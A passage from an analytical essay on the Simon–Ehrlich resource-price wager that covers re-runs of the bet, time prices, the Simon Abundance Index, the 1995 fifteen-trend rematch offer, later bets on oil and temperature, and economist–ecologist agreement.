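In their 1996 account, the Ehrlichs blamed the result on the recession and the oil price, and noted that copper cost about 10 per cent more in real terms in 1989 than in 1975. They were right about the recession, but their copper comparison replaces the agreed dates with more convenient ones. They concluded that bets are "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future" (quoted in Econlib, 2008).

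Some of Ehrlich's supporters argued that he had bet on the wrong indicator. As Meadows described their view, prices have almost nothing to do with physical scarcity until a resource is nearly gone. They thought he should have chosen ore quality, the capital needed to produce a tonne of metal, or the effort of finding the next deposit. Meadows complained that such figures were hard to obtain. These measures would have made a better test than prices, since cartels and oil shocks affect them less, but they wouldn't necessarily have favoured Ehrlich. Barnett and Morse had used a measure of this kind, and their results for minerals supported Simon.

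Simon remained confident after winning. He offered to repeat the bet for $20,000, and in 1996 he was still writing that all the data from the past had falsified the theory of impending scarcity. He made only one small concession. When asked whether warnings of disaster might have helped to improve the environment, he agreed that people who warn of real trouble do help, but said he knew of no evidence that false warnings did any good on balance.

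The result had little effect on either man's standing among his colleagues. According to the Breakthrough Institute, Ehrlich and his wife won more than a million dollars in prizes during the 1990s, while Simon's already below-average salary shrank after inflation. Simon complained that being wrong only increased the doomsayers' influence, and he began wearing devil's horns when he gave talks. In 1995 Ehrlich told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would be "great for humanity" if Simon disappeared from the face of the Earth.

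Sabin faults both men. He writes that the bet proved neither that markets will keep lowering mineral prices nor that Ehrlich's fears for the environment were foolish. In his view, Ehrlich's failed forecasts damaged the credibility of later warnings about climate change, and Simon celebrated cleaner air and water without admitting that environmentalists had forced through many of the laws responsible. Desrochers (2026) complains that Sabin makes Simon the main villain. That seems unfair, since Sabin writes in his closing chapter that human history has not matched Ehrlich's predictions and that excessive pessimism also does harm.

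The best evidence that anybody changed his mind appeared only after Ehrlich's death. In Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet*, the law professor James Salzman, Ehrlich's friend for thirty years, recalls several conversations with him about the wager. Ehrlich admitted to him that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how strongly markets can drive down commodity prices, and added that only an idiot could go thirty years without changing his mind.

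Ehrlich also told Salzman that he had come to see the importance of public goods, benefits such as clean air and a stable climate that everyone shares and nobody can buy or sell. Salzman concludes from this that Ehrlich won in many respects, because the most valuable things nature provides have no price for markets to respond to. The point about markets is sound, but the wager did not test it, so it doesn't change the result.

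This account is a friend's memory of private conversations, but it is believable because the admission is unflattering and quite limited. Ehrlich changed his mind about how commodity markets work but not about where humanity was heading. In a 2011 interview that Sabin quotes, he still said that people were on course to destroy their life-support systems and that "society as we know it is going to collapse".

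## The same wager over other decades

Simon and Ehrlich bet on a single decade, which began when metals were unusually expensive and included a recession. Price records for the same five metals go back to 1900, so economists can work out who would have won in other decades.

### Re-runs with the same five metals

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, simulated the bet for every starting year from 1900 to 1998. For each bet, they put equal amounts of imaginary money into chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and calculated the metals' value ten years later, adjusted for consumer price inflation. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8 per cent. The real bet fell in one of the 15 worst decades for holding the metals, and the best decade was the last, from 1998 to 2008. Kiel and colleagues concluded that Simon may have just been lucky,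 and that nobody should use his win as an argument against environmental regulation.

*Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the wager as a short sale, in which the seller profits if the price falls. Simon was the seller and Ehrlich the buyer. Emmett and Grabowski could then use the tools of finance to assess how well each man had chosen, given what he could have known in 1980.

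Neither Simon nor Ehrlich chose very well, according to the blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), which quotes the paper at length. Simon believed that resource prices in general were falling, so he should have insisted on betting on as many materials as possible. By letting Ehrlich choose, he risked losing because a few prices happened to rise. Ehrlich was confident that prices would rise, yet he chose metals that were less sensitive to the general trend than others. He would also have lost with the most sensitive metals, and a wider selection would only have saved him a few hundred dollars.

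Emmett and Grabowski then simulated resource prices to see what would happen if the two men repeated the bet many times. Simon won 37 per cent of the time, close to his 38.4 per cent in the historical re-run. This adds little independent support, because the odds in such a simulation have to come from past prices.

Other re-runs were more favorable to Simon. Emmett himself had reached a different result in 2005, when he and D. McClintick found, in an article quoted by Kiel and colleagues, that Simon would have won five of the ten decades of the twentieth century by large margins, and a single bet over the whole century. The economist Mark Perry found that Simon would have won again from 1990 to 2000. Our World in Data treated each metal as a separate bet in each calendar decade since 1900, and found that the two men would have come out about even.

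| Re-run | Bets | Correction | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClintick and Emmett | 10 calendar decades | Inflation | 50% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal in each calendar decade | Consumer prices | About half |
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year intervals | Consumer prices | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 twenty-five-year intervals | Consumer prices | 40.5% |
| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated decades | Not applicable | 37% |

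### How the results fit together

These results are compatible, partly because of how the wager paid out. Suppose that in ten years two of the five metals double in price, two halve and one does not change. The original $1,000 becomes

$400 + $400 + $100 + $100 + $200 = $1,200

and Ehrlich wins $200. Over the next ten years every price returns to where it started, and the two men bet again with $200 on each metal. The metals that had halved now double, the ones that had doubled now halve, and Ehrlich wins another $200. He has won both bets, although no metal costs more than it did twenty years earlier.

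This happens because a metal's value rises by $200 if its price doubles but falls by only $100 if its price halves. A basket with equal money on each metal therefore favours Ehrlich whenever prices swing widely, even without an upward trend. Counting each metal separately removes this advantage, which helps to explain why Our World in Data found an even split.

The 12.8 per cent average return looks like the result of such swings. Metals that steadily gained 12.8 per cent every ten years would gain about 35 per cent over twenty-five years, but Kiel and colleagues found an average gain of only 15 per cent. The same steady growth would also have more than quadrupled the metals' real price between 1900 and 2019, whereas Our World in Data finds that prices fluctuated around a fairly constant level.

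Simon can also lose most of the short bets and still win the long one if his wins are larger. A price that rises by 20 per cent in each of three decades and halves in the fourth ends up 14 per cent below its starting point, even though Ehrlich wins three of the four bets. The twentieth century also ended at a good time for Simon, because commodity prices were very low in the late 1990s.

### How much evidence a century contains

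Nearly all of the ninety-nine bets overlap, so they provide less evidence than ninety-nine independent bets would. A bet from 1900 to 1910 shares nine of its ten years with a bet from 1901 to 1911, so a single jump in prices can decide ten bets in a row. The period contains only about ten decades that do not overlap.

This greatly affects what the 61 wins can prove. If the 99 bets were independent and each man had an even chance, Ehrlich would win 61 or more only about 1.3 per cent of the time. With ten independent bets, he would win six or more about 38 per cent of the time. The record is therefore too short to show that Ehrlich had the better side of the bet, and the same would be true for Simon if the numbers were reversed.

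One unusual decade can also change the average considerably. In a draft of the paper, *Luck or Skill?* (2009), Kiel and colleagues found an average return of 10.5 per cent using one year less of data. Adding the decade from 1998 to 2008 raised it to 12.8 per cent. If nothing else in the data changed, the metals' real price must have more than tripled over that decade. China's rapidly growing industry needed enormous amounts of metal at the time.

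The choice of start and end dates matters for the same reason. Our World in Data points out that nickel and chromium would have counted as wins for Ehrlich if the bet had ended in 1989. The World Bank's *Post-Pandemic Commodity Cycles* (2025) reports that commodity prices fell sharply in early 2020 and reached historical highs in 2022. A bet would have heavily favored Ehrlich if it started in early 2020 and Simon if it started in mid-2022.

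### A wider range of commodities

Including more commodities makes the result depend less on the prices of five metals. The economist David Jacks maintains one of the broadest long-run series. *From boom to bust* (Jacks 2024) covers 42 commodities from 1850 to 2023, including grains, meat, timber, fuels and metals, and combines them into price indices that start in 1900. When he weights each commodity by the value of its production in 1975, their average real price rises as follows.

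| Starting year | Real increase by 2023 | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | 0.28% |
| 1950 | 47% | 0.53% |
| 1975 | 16% | 0.31% |

Simon had offered to bet that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run. By this measure it did rise, though very slowly. The increase was also far smaller than Ehrlich expected, given that the world's population grew about fivefold over the same 123 years.

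The size of the increase depends heavily on the weights. *160-year study of real commodity prices sees beginning of the end* summarises an earlier edition of the study, which weighted 30 commodities by the value of their production in 2011 and found an increase of 252 per cent since 1900. A commodity that has become expensive makes up more of the total value of production, so weights from a recent year favour commodities whose prices have risen. Prices in 2011 were also close to the peak of a boom.

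Jacks finds three complete cycles since 1900, in which prices stayed above their long-run trend for years at a time. The latest began in 1996, peaked in 2010 and was close to its lowest point in 2023. If a cycle lasts more than twenty-five years, the result of a ten-year bet depends mainly on where in the cycle the bet begins. Three cycles provide even less independent evidence than ten separate decades would.

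In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner (2025) checks the original bet using the newest figures in the series, which run to 2024. He adds tungsten prices to 2019 from another source because Jacks does not include that metal. The average for all 42 commodities was lower in 2024 than in 1980. Of the five metals in the bet, only copper and chromium were more expensive than in 1980. Only copper and nickel were cheaper than in 1900, so Ehrlich wins on copper if the bet starts in 1980, but Simon does if it starts in 1900.

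Kirchner considers the slight upward trend since 1950 more consistent with Simon's optimism than with Ehrlich's fears. Our World in Data reaches a similar judgement about metals for a better reason, the growth in production. The world now mines 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel as in 1900, yet neither costs dramatically more in real terms, so supply must have kept up with demand.

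### Prices in hours of work

All these comparisons correct prices for inflation. Simon's followers prefer to compare them with incomes, which can reverse the result. They use the time price, the number of hours a person has to work to buy something:

time price = money price / hourly income

Human Progress' *Luck or insight*, by Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, gives the figures for the five metals from 1900 to 2019. Their money price rose by 2,909 per cent, to about 30 times its original level. The hourly pay of American blue-collar workers rose by 23,485 per cent, to about 236 times its original level. The time price in 2019, as a share of the time price in 1900, was therefore

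30.09 / 235.85 = 0.128

so it had fallen by 87 per cent. An hour's work bought nearly eight times as much metal as in 1900. Consumer prices had meanwhile risen about thirtyfold as well, so the real price of the metals had hardly changed.

Pooley and Tupy also repeated the ten-year bets, using time prices and data that run eleven years longer than those of Kiel and colleagues. Simon won 54 per cent of the bets, with an average return of about 2 per cent. Pooley and Tupy then applied a clause in the 1980 contract that cancelled the bet if it ended while the United States was at war. This removed 37 bets, and Simon won 70 per cent of the remaining 73.

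The second result is less convincing. The figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the excluded bets were wins for Ehrlich. The paper counts the War on Terror as a war, so the excluded years include part of the commodity boom after 2000, which had much more to do with Chinese demand than with American military operations.

The first result raises the question of which correction is right. *"Superabundance" Review*, an economist's review of a book by Tupy and Pooley, argues that correcting for inflation shows only whether a good's price rose faster than the prices of other goods, while the time price shows whether people can afford it more easily. That is a good reason to use time prices to study living standards, which were Simon's main concern.

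Time prices are a poorer guide to whether a resource is becoming harder to obtain. Suppose that real wages double because factories and offices become more productive, while the real price of copper rises by 50 per cent because the best ore is gone. The time price of copper would fall by a quarter, and Human Progress would count copper as more abundant. The Center for Global Development quotes Simon as calling rising wages "a clear indication that people are becoming more scarce". By that reasoning, a time price can fall because metal has become more plentiful or because workers have become more valuable.

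The choice of wage also matters over a long period. By 2019 an hour's work bought an unskilled worker 4.9 times as much of the metals as in 1900, and a blue-collar worker 7.8 times as much. The choice matters less for recent decades because, according to the review of the book, different series for American wages show much the same trend after 1973.

### The Simon Abundance Index

Pooley and Tupy also publish the Simon Abundance Index through Human Progress, a website that Tupy edits at the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank. It combines the time prices of 50 basic commodities with the size of the world's population. According to Human Progress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026), the time prices fell by an average of 70.9 per cent between 1980 and 2025. An hour's work therefore bought 3.44 times as much as before. World population grew to 1.85 times its 1980 level, and the index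 multiplies the two:

1.85 × 3.44 × 100 = 636.4

The index was set at 100 for 1980, so Human Progress concludes that resources became 536 per cent more abundant. All 50 commodities had lower time prices in 2025 than in 1980. The index has not risen continuously, and it peaked at 700.8 in 2020.

Multiplying by population is hard to justify in a test of whether population growth makes resources scarcer. If the population doubled and an hour's work bought as much as before, the index would rise from 100 to 200. If an hour's work bought a third less, the index would still rise to 133. Population growth that made everybody poorer could therefore appear as increasing abundance. The index counts a larger population as a benefit in itself, which is part of what Simon and Ehrlich disagreed about.

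The conclusion of the report on the index describes the planet as more than six times better supplied per capita, but that number is for the total, and the figure per person is 3.44. An ecologist might also read the larger number differently, since people who can afford six times as many raw materials in total are likely to dig up, burn and harvest more of them.

Anand Shankar, an economics doctoral student answering a reader's question in Iowa State University's *Is the Simon abundance index any good?*, also criticised the use of average income. When top incomes rise fastest, the average exaggerates how much an ordinary worker has gained. He noted that the index had received little peer review as of 2021. Starting in 1980 also increases the measured gain, because commodity prices were high then. An earlier start would probably reduce the gain but not remove it, since incomes have grown so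 much faster than commodity prices.

Even people who doubt parts of the method can accept the main finding about affordability. In *An Economic Case Against Environmental Doomsayers* (2023), the journalist Peter Coy agreed with Tupy and Pooley that the world was not running out of critical resources. He objected that they did not take climate change nearly seriously enough and played down inequality, but neither objection depends on resource prices.

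### Whether prices can measure scarcity at all

Some ecological economists think the whole exercise is a mistake. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, answered Kiel and colleagues in the same journal. He agreed that Simon was lucky, but argued that both men had misunderstood what they were betting on. In his view, resource prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to one another, not their absolute scarcity.

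If every metal became twice as hard to mine, a tonne of copper would still trade for as much tin as before, so comparing metals with each other would not show the change. The wager compared metals with consumer goods in general, which would show at least part of the increase. Time prices, which compare metals with labour, would show more of it. Lawn's objection is therefore weaker against using prices to measure a general rise in the cost of obtaining resources. It is stronger against using them to judge how much remains in the ground, because prices reflect that only as well as the owners can foresee a shortage.

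Richard Norgaard, an economist at Berkeley, based a more thorough objection on this dependence on the owners' knowledge. In *Economic indicators of resource scarcity* (1990), he argued that if the people who own and trade resources know how scarce those resources are, prices will reflect this, but then economists could simply ask them. If they do not know, prices are "as likely to indicate their ignorance as the reality". Economists cannot tell whether the traders are well informed without already knowing how scarce the resources are.

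Norgaard had worked out the argument in more detail in *The Scarcity of Resource Economics* (1986). Barnett and Morse's method assumes that companies use the best deposits first, but companies often do not know where those are. He cites a study of American oil and gas from 1944, in which newly discovered fields produced more per well than the older ones they replaced. Costs can then fall because companies happened to start with poorer deposits. Hotelling's rule requires even more knowledge, because owners have to know the total stock.

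Norgaard also criticised how economists use substitution. If aluminium can replace copper in electric cables, he argued, economists should study the supply of both metals together, instead of treating aluminium as proof that copper's scarcity does not matter. A broad index such as Jacks's partly meets this objection, because it includes many possible substitutes and would rise if they all became more expensive.

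Norgaard quotes the economists' standard answer from Carl Kaysen's 1972 review of *The Limits to Growth*: "Resources are properly measured in economic, not physical, terms." A tonne of copper in rock means little until somebody knows how deep the rock lies, how to process it and what people would pay for the metal. Prices reflect geology, technology, wages and demand together, which no physical measure does.

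This answer shows why physical figures cannot simply replace prices, but it does not address Norgaard's point about ignorance. A better reply is that traders can be partly informed. One company knows its own mine, another knows a new way to process ore, and a cable manufacturer knows how easily it could switch to aluminium. Because each of them can affect the price, looking at the price is more useful than asking any one of them. Traders also lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to find out more.

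Traders' record can be partly tested. If traders in 1900 had badly underestimated how scarce metals were, prices should have risen steeply during the following century and stayed high as the shortage became obvious. Prices rose steeply several times but did not stay high, even though production multiplied. Traders may sometimes have been right by luck, but it is hard to believe that luck explains their record over several generations and many materials. Norgaard was therefore too pessimistic in treating prices as no better than a guess.

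His argument is much stronger for the distant future. Nobody can yet check today's prices against those of 2200, and without a market for copper that far ahead, traders have little reason to learn about it. The past record is also less reassuring if the conditions that produced it could end. Norgaard wanted economists to work with natural scientists to study ore quality, technology and energy use. He also wanted them to count the cost of developing the technology that offsets scarcity, including the cost of educating the people who invent and use it. He joked that if enrolment kept following its century-long trend, everybody of working age would be in school by 2062.

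The ecological economist Giorgos Kallis replied to Tupy and Pooley in Cato Unbound's *Why Malthus’s Gospel of Growth Was, and Still Is, Wrong* (2021), combining Norgaard's point with the problem of externalities, the harm that prices leave out. He accepts that Simon won and that Ehrlich was wrong about famines and shortages, but writes that "The problem now is not scarcity, but damage." For example, cheap fossil fuels helped companies extract metals at low cost, but the price of the metals did not include the resulting climate damage. Kallis also cites a United Nations panel's finding that resource use causes 80 per cent of the world's biodiversity loss. A falling metal price is not evidence against either kind of damage. People have to measure both directly, through temperatures, emissions and the number of surviving species.

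## The rematch Simon refused, and later bets

Metal prices leave out most environmental damage, so Ehrlich next tried to bet on the damage directly. In 1995 he and Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, offered Simon fifteen bets of $1,000 each on trends such as global temperature, the area of tropical forest and deaths from AIDS. Simon turned them all down and suggested betting on measures of human welfare instead, but the two sides never agreed on terms.

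### The fifteen trends

Simon began the exchange with an article in the *San Francisco Chronicle* on 12 May 1995. MAHB (2014), the website of an environmental group that Ehrlich helped to found, quotes Simon's claim that "every measure of material and environmental welfare" had improved in the United States and worldwide. Simon also challenged environmentalists to bet on "any trend pertaining to material human welfare", as The Scientist's *Notebook* reported at the time. Much of the quarrel that followed arose because his claim included the environment while his challenge covered only material welfare.

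Ehrlich and Schneider answered in the same newspaper a few days later. They offered to bet that all of the following would happen between 1994 and 2004.

| Group | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Climate and air | Higher temperatures; more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the atmosphere; more ozone in the lower atmosphere; higher sulphur dioxide emissions in Asia |
| Land and food | Less fertile cropland, less farm soil, less rice and wheat, and a smaller ocean fish catch, all per person |
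| Forests and species | Less virgin tropical moist forest; less firewood per person in developing countries; fewer plant and animal species |
| Health | More deaths from AIDS; lower sperm counts and more reproductive disorders |
| Inequality | A wider gap in wealth between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity |

In their 1996 book, Paul and Anne Ehrlich wrote that using fifteen trends would keep a statistical fluke from deciding the bet. That works only if the trends are fairly independent. But five of them were amounts per person, which population growth tends to lower together, and two of those five, cropland and farm soil, were almost the same thing.

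Some of the predictions were also very safe. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air had risen every year since regular measurements began in 1958. For temperature, Ehrlich and Schneider compared 2002–2004 with 1992–1994, which was a cool period because haze from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo reflected sunlight.

The Ehrlichs hoped that Simon would withdraw his claim or pay $10,000 to $15,000 to environmental charities. Failing that, they wanted the public to see that he would not back his words with money. They believed they had achieved this last aim.

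### Simon's reasons for refusing

Simon said Ehrlich and Schneider's offer was like a bet on the weather or the state of the track at the Olympics, when his prediction was that the athletes would keep improving. He preferred measures of how well people live: life expectancy, illness and death rates, calorie intake, food prices, food output, fish consumption (including farmed fish), and deaths from skin cancer, which would reflect damage to the ozone layer. He never turned the list into a formal bet.

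In *Care to Wager Again?*, a two-part study of the offer, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) found that Simon had two further reasons for refusing it. He thought governments caused many environmental problems by interfering with markets or failing to protect property rights, so a worsening trend might not count against free markets. He also believed a version of the environmental Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that pollution rises while a poor country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to clean up. If he was right, sulphur dioxide emissions in Asia could rise until 2004 and fall later.

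Ehrlich and Schneider would not change the list. The Ehrlichs argued that negative trends were a fair test because Simon had said all trends were positive, and that harmful trends need attention even when others are improving. They had a good case against Simon's claim, because a single worsening measure of environmental welfare would refute it. Simon had a better case under the terms of his challenge, since a smaller wheat crop per person would not necessarily make anyone worse off. But mortality was on his own list, so he could hardly call AIDS deaths an indirect measure.

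Ehrlich's friend Salzman objects in Legal Planet that clean air and a stable climate plainly affect welfare even though they have no price, and he gives lung disease from polluted air as an example. This is a good argument for including pollution in a bet, but it doesn't justify the whole list, which also contained traded goods such as rice, wheat and firewood. Deaths from air pollution would have been a better indicator than emissions, because they measure harm to people directly and markets do not price them.

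In an article for AIER, a free-market research institute, Geloso argues that governments made climate change worse by subsidising fuel. He cites studies estimating that ending the subsidies would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 36 per cent, and concludes that the climate trends vindicate Simon's arguments even though Simon would have lost the bets. That conclusion goes too far, because even with emissions a third lower, carbon dioxide would still have accumulated, only more slowly. Every large market also has some government interference, so if Simon's supporters can blame it for any bad result, no result can count against his arguments.

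### Who would have won

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak examined the data for all fifteen trends, extended them beyond 2004, and did the same for Simon's preferred measures. The counts come from the long extracts in *Truth Serum*.

| Indicators | Ehrlich and Schneider win | Simon wins | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fifteen trends, to 2004 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| The fifteen trends, with later data | 9 | 3 | 3 |
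| Simon's measures, with later data | Skin cancer | All the others | None |

If Simon had accepted, he would have owed a net $10,000 in 2005.

AIDS shows how much the end date matters. Deaths rose steeply during the ten years of the proposed bet, as Ehrlich and Schneider predicted, but peaked around 2005 and then fell as treatment spread. Someone who looked only at 2004 would have seen a worsening disaster and missed the progress people made in controlling it over the next ten years.

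Simon's own measures mostly improved. Average life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004 and 72.6 by 2018. The world's food supply per person increased. Fish consumption per person rose by 7 per cent in the first ten years and by another 17 per cent by 2015. Age-adjusted skin cancer rates, however, rose slightly.

Desrochers and colleagues concluded that these results "largely validated" Simon's optimism. They clearly side with Simon. In a 2026 article on Sabin's book, Desrochers praised Simon for following the evidence wherever it led and wrote that facts had disproved Ehrlich's framework "time and again". Their sympathies make their count for 2004 more believable, since it went eleven to one against Simon. Their conclusion is less convincing because it depends on a later end date and different indicators. The Ehrlichs had defended themselves in much the same way after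 1990, when they picked other years for copper and said that metals were the wrong thing to measure. Even with the later data, Ehrlich and Schneider lead nine to three on their own list.

Several trends were also hard to score. "Fertile cropland", for example, does not appear as a quantity in the technical literature, so Desrochers and colleagues had to find substitute data or reason out the result. They called such indicators "problematic". In their second paper they used the same word for indicators that hardly support the Ehrlich–Schneider outlook even when they worsen, such as land per person. Separate terms for these two faults would have been clearer. Statisticians can measure land per person reasonably well, and the objection is that it reveals little about welfare. Nobody has been able to count the number of species, although it matters a great deal to the limits view.

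### Why cropland could not settle anything

Ehrlich and Schneider were almost certain to win the bet on cropland per person. World population grew by about 14 per cent between 1994 and 2004, so farmers would have had to create 14 per cent more fertile land just to keep the amount per person from falling.

But Simon expected the same fall. He had argued since 1981 that farmers need less and less land to feed each person, because yields rise. If A is the area of cropland, N the number of people and y the yield per hectare, then food per person is

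F = y × A / N

A falling A/N therefore reduces food per person only if yields rise too slowly to make up for it. Suppose 100 people live off 100 hectares that each yield one tonne of grain, and the population then grows to 114.

| | At the start | If yields stay the same | If yields rise by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hectares per person | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Tonnes of grain per person | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.14 |

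The middle column shows the future that people who held the limits view feared, and the last column shows the one Simon expected. Ehrlich would have collected $1,000 in either case.

How far a result should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it is under one theory than under the other. Take a reader who thinks the two views equally probable. If the limits view gives a 99 per cent chance that cropland per person will fall, and the substitution view gives 95 per cent, then after seeing it fall she should put the probability of the limits view at

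0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 0.51

so she has learned almost nothing. Food per person would have been a much better test. Suppose that the limits view gives a 70 per cent chance of a fall, and the substitution view only 10 per cent. A fall would then raise her probability for the limits view from 50 to 88 per cent, and a rise would lower it to 25 per cent.

Much of the list had the same weakness. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, asked in Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* why Ehrlich and Schneider had chosen rice and wheat instead of calories, and the gap between rich and poor instead of the income of the poorest tenth. A reader of Econlib (2008) calculated from United Nations figures that the world's production of rice and wheat fell from about 196 kilograms per person in 1992–94 to 185 in 2002–04. Ehrlich and Schneider were right about the crops, but people had more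 to eat because they got more of their food from other sources.

Fish are a similar case. The ocean catch per person fell, which both sides could have expected because crews overfish waters that nobody owns and fish farms then take over part of the market. The higher total supply supports Simon's view that people find substitutes, but less strongly than it appears to, because most of the growth was in China. Outside China, fish supply per person in 2003 was about the same as in the mid-1980s.

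Caplan argues in *Truth Serum* that if Simon was right about the world, all three men should have expected him to lose the fifteen bets and to win bets on the measures in his own list. Caplan counts this in Simon's favour, but a good test also needs the other side to expect a different result, and on life expectancy it probably didn't. Life expectancy had been rising for decades, and by 1995 Ehrlich was no longer predicting that it would fall within ten years. He could accept another good decade and still expect disaster later.

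Food prices and calorie intake were better choices, because people who believed in limits expected food to become scarcer as population grew. On this evidence, Simon was right about food over the period. The climate trends instead tested whether people were changing the atmosphere. Ehrlich and Schneider were right that they were, and Simon's theory about resources gave him no particular reason to disagree.

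### Whether betting improves arguments

Caplan argues more generally that people think and speak more carefully when they may have to bet. Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in 1968. Caplan wrote in Econlib that when money was at stake in 1995, Ehrlich had to settle for predictions such as rising inequality. Caplan later called betting a "truth serum" strong enough to make even doomsayers reasonable for a while.

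This is partly true, and it applies to Simon too. He claimed in a newspaper that every measure of environmental welfare had improved, but when offered a bet on fifteen trends, he retreated to direct measures of human welfare. The prospect of paying made both men state more precisely what they would defend.

But the fifteen predictions may have been mild because Ehrlich and Schneider wanted to win. Caplan points out that anyone can offer terms that no sensible opponent would accept, and that a bet is informative only when both sides accept it. One of his readers asked whether offering Caplan a bet that the sun will rise tomorrow would count as a "win". If bettors can always offer safe terms, a modest bet doesn't show that their beliefs are modest. Ehrlich was still predicting the collapse of society in 2011, so his beliefs were not modest.

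### Timber, oil and temperature

Simon did make another bet, and lost it. In 1996 he bet David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University in Alabama, $1,000 that the real price of pine timber would fall over the next five years. Timber was a risky choice because it was the exception in Barnett and Morse's study. In 1997 Simon concluded that the price would probably stay above its 1996 level, and he paid South about four years early. The price did stay above that level. Although Simon conceded this forecast early, nothing suggests that he gave up the theory behind it.

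South won again on oil. In October 2000, when a barrel cost about $30, the economist Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi bet him $1,000 that the real price would fall to $25 by 2010. A barrel cost $81 when the bet ended, or about $65 in 2000 dollars.

The best-known oil bet had the opposite result. In 2005 Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker, thought that world oil production would soon decline and that the price, then about $65 a barrel, would more than triple. John Tierney, the journalist who had made the 1980 wager famous, recounts in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Economic Optimism?* (2010) that he telephoned Simmons to suggest a bet. Simmons offered to stake $5,000 that the average price in 2010 would be at least $200 a barrel in 2005 dollars. Simon's widow, Rita, put up half of Tierney's stake.

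Oil climbed to $145 in the summer of 2008 and fell below $50 after the financial crisis that autumn. It averaged just under $80 in 2010, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died that August, and his colleagues conceded the bet. His friend Steve Andrews called it "a bet too far" but maintained that the era of cheap oil was over.

Sabin calls this a humiliating defeat for people who believe in impending scarcity. It was a bad forecast, since even the highest price of the period would not have won Simmons the bet. But the real price had risen by about 9 per cent, so he would have won about $460 under the rules of the 1980 wager, where the loser paid only the change in value. The results of the oil bets depended heavily on the threshold. Madjd-Sadjadi lost because oil had become more expensive, while Simmons lost even though it had, because the price rose far less than he predicted. Simmons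 is also a counterexample to Caplan's argument, because the chance to bet did not lead him to soften his forecast.

Philip Yam, an editor at *Scientific American*, made a different objection in *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet* (2010). He argued that an oil shortage might be unlikely and still worth preparing for, because it would do so much harm. Someone who puts the chance of a shortage at 10 per cent should refuse an even-money bet that it will happen, but may sensibly pay to guard against it. So one can follow Tierney's advice to bet against doomsday predictions and still take some of them seriously. Simmons's case was different because he had said that the price would triple, not just that it might.

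An optimist had lost a bet on global temperature in 1990. James Hansen, who headed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, offered to wager that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record. According to Meadows, Hansen accepted a demanding definition, under which the same year had to set records for the land surface, the ocean surface and the lower atmosphere. Hugh Ellsaesser, a climatologist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who doubted the greenhouse warnings, bet $100 against him. Hansen won within six months, when 1990 set all three records. "I think he lucked out," Ellsaesser said, adding that the result did not change his opinion.

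Luck alone is a poor explanation for Hansen's win. Surface records went back about 110 years, so if the climate had no trend and each year were independent, the chance that one of the next three years would be the warmest on record was only 3 in 113, or 2.7 per cent. But warm years tend to come in runs, and the 1980s had been warm. Someone who attributed that warmth to a natural fluctuation would have given Hansen a much better chance of winning, and so would have had less reason to change their mind when he won.

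Hansen was lucky with his timing, though. After Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world cooled for a couple of years. If he had made the same bet about 1992 to 1994, he would have lost, even though the planet was still warming in the long run.

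## Where economists and ecologists came to agree

The bets did not bring Ehrlich and Simon any closer, but other economists and ecologists had begun to write papers together while the two men were still quarrelling. Ehrlich and Schneider joined them in 2004. These joint papers are the best evidence that the two camps could converge. In them, economists and ecologists agreed that people pay too little for the use of nature and that damage to living systems can be sudden and permanent. They did not agree on whether growth can continue, and surveys show that researchers are still divided on this, largely by discipline.

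### The 1995 paper

In 1994 the Beijer International Institute of Ecological Economics, part of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, held a three-day meeting near Stockholm to find out whether ecologists and economists could agree about growth and carrying capacity. The meeting led to a two-page article in *Science*, *Economic Growth, Carrying Capacity, and the Environment* (Arrow, Bolin and colleagues, 1995). Its eleven authors included four economists (the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, Partha Dasgupta, Karl-Göran Mäler and Charles Perrings) and four ecologists (C. S. Holling, Bengt-Owe Jansson, Simon Levin and David Pimentel). Bert Bolin was a meteorologist, and Robert Costanza and Carl Folke worked in ecological economics, which draws on both disciplines.

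The economists accepted that growth does not protect the environment by itself. Some other economists had argued that it does, citing the environmental Kuznets curve. Arrow and colleagues agreed that the curve holds for pollutants such as sulphur and soot, which cause harm nearby and soon after their release. But carbon dioxide emissions often kept rising with income, and nobody had shown that soils or forests follow the curve. Countries can also reduce one pollutant by producing more of another, or by moving the pollution abroad. Where emissions had fallen, new laws and incentives were mostly responsible, and these tend to be weak when the people harmed are poor, foreign or not yet born.

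The ecologists gave up the idea of a fixed carrying capacity. The joint paper maintains that the planet's capacity has limits, but that these depend on technology, what people want and how they produce it. It adds that "a single number for human carrying capacity would be meaningless." Economists had long made this objection to Ehrlich's famine forecast. The ecologists also accepted that population and the economy might keep growing "at least for some period of time" if people managed resources better and received clear signals of scarcity.

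The authors recommended paying attention to resilience rather than carrying capacity. Resilience is the size of the disturbance that an ecosystem can absorb before it flips into a different state. The possibility of such flips makes the problem of missing prices worse. A price or a tax can signal damage that builds up gradually, but an ecosystem may show little sign of trouble before it flips, and may not flip back. The authors therefore wanted governments to act cautiously even though nobody knew exactly where the limits were.

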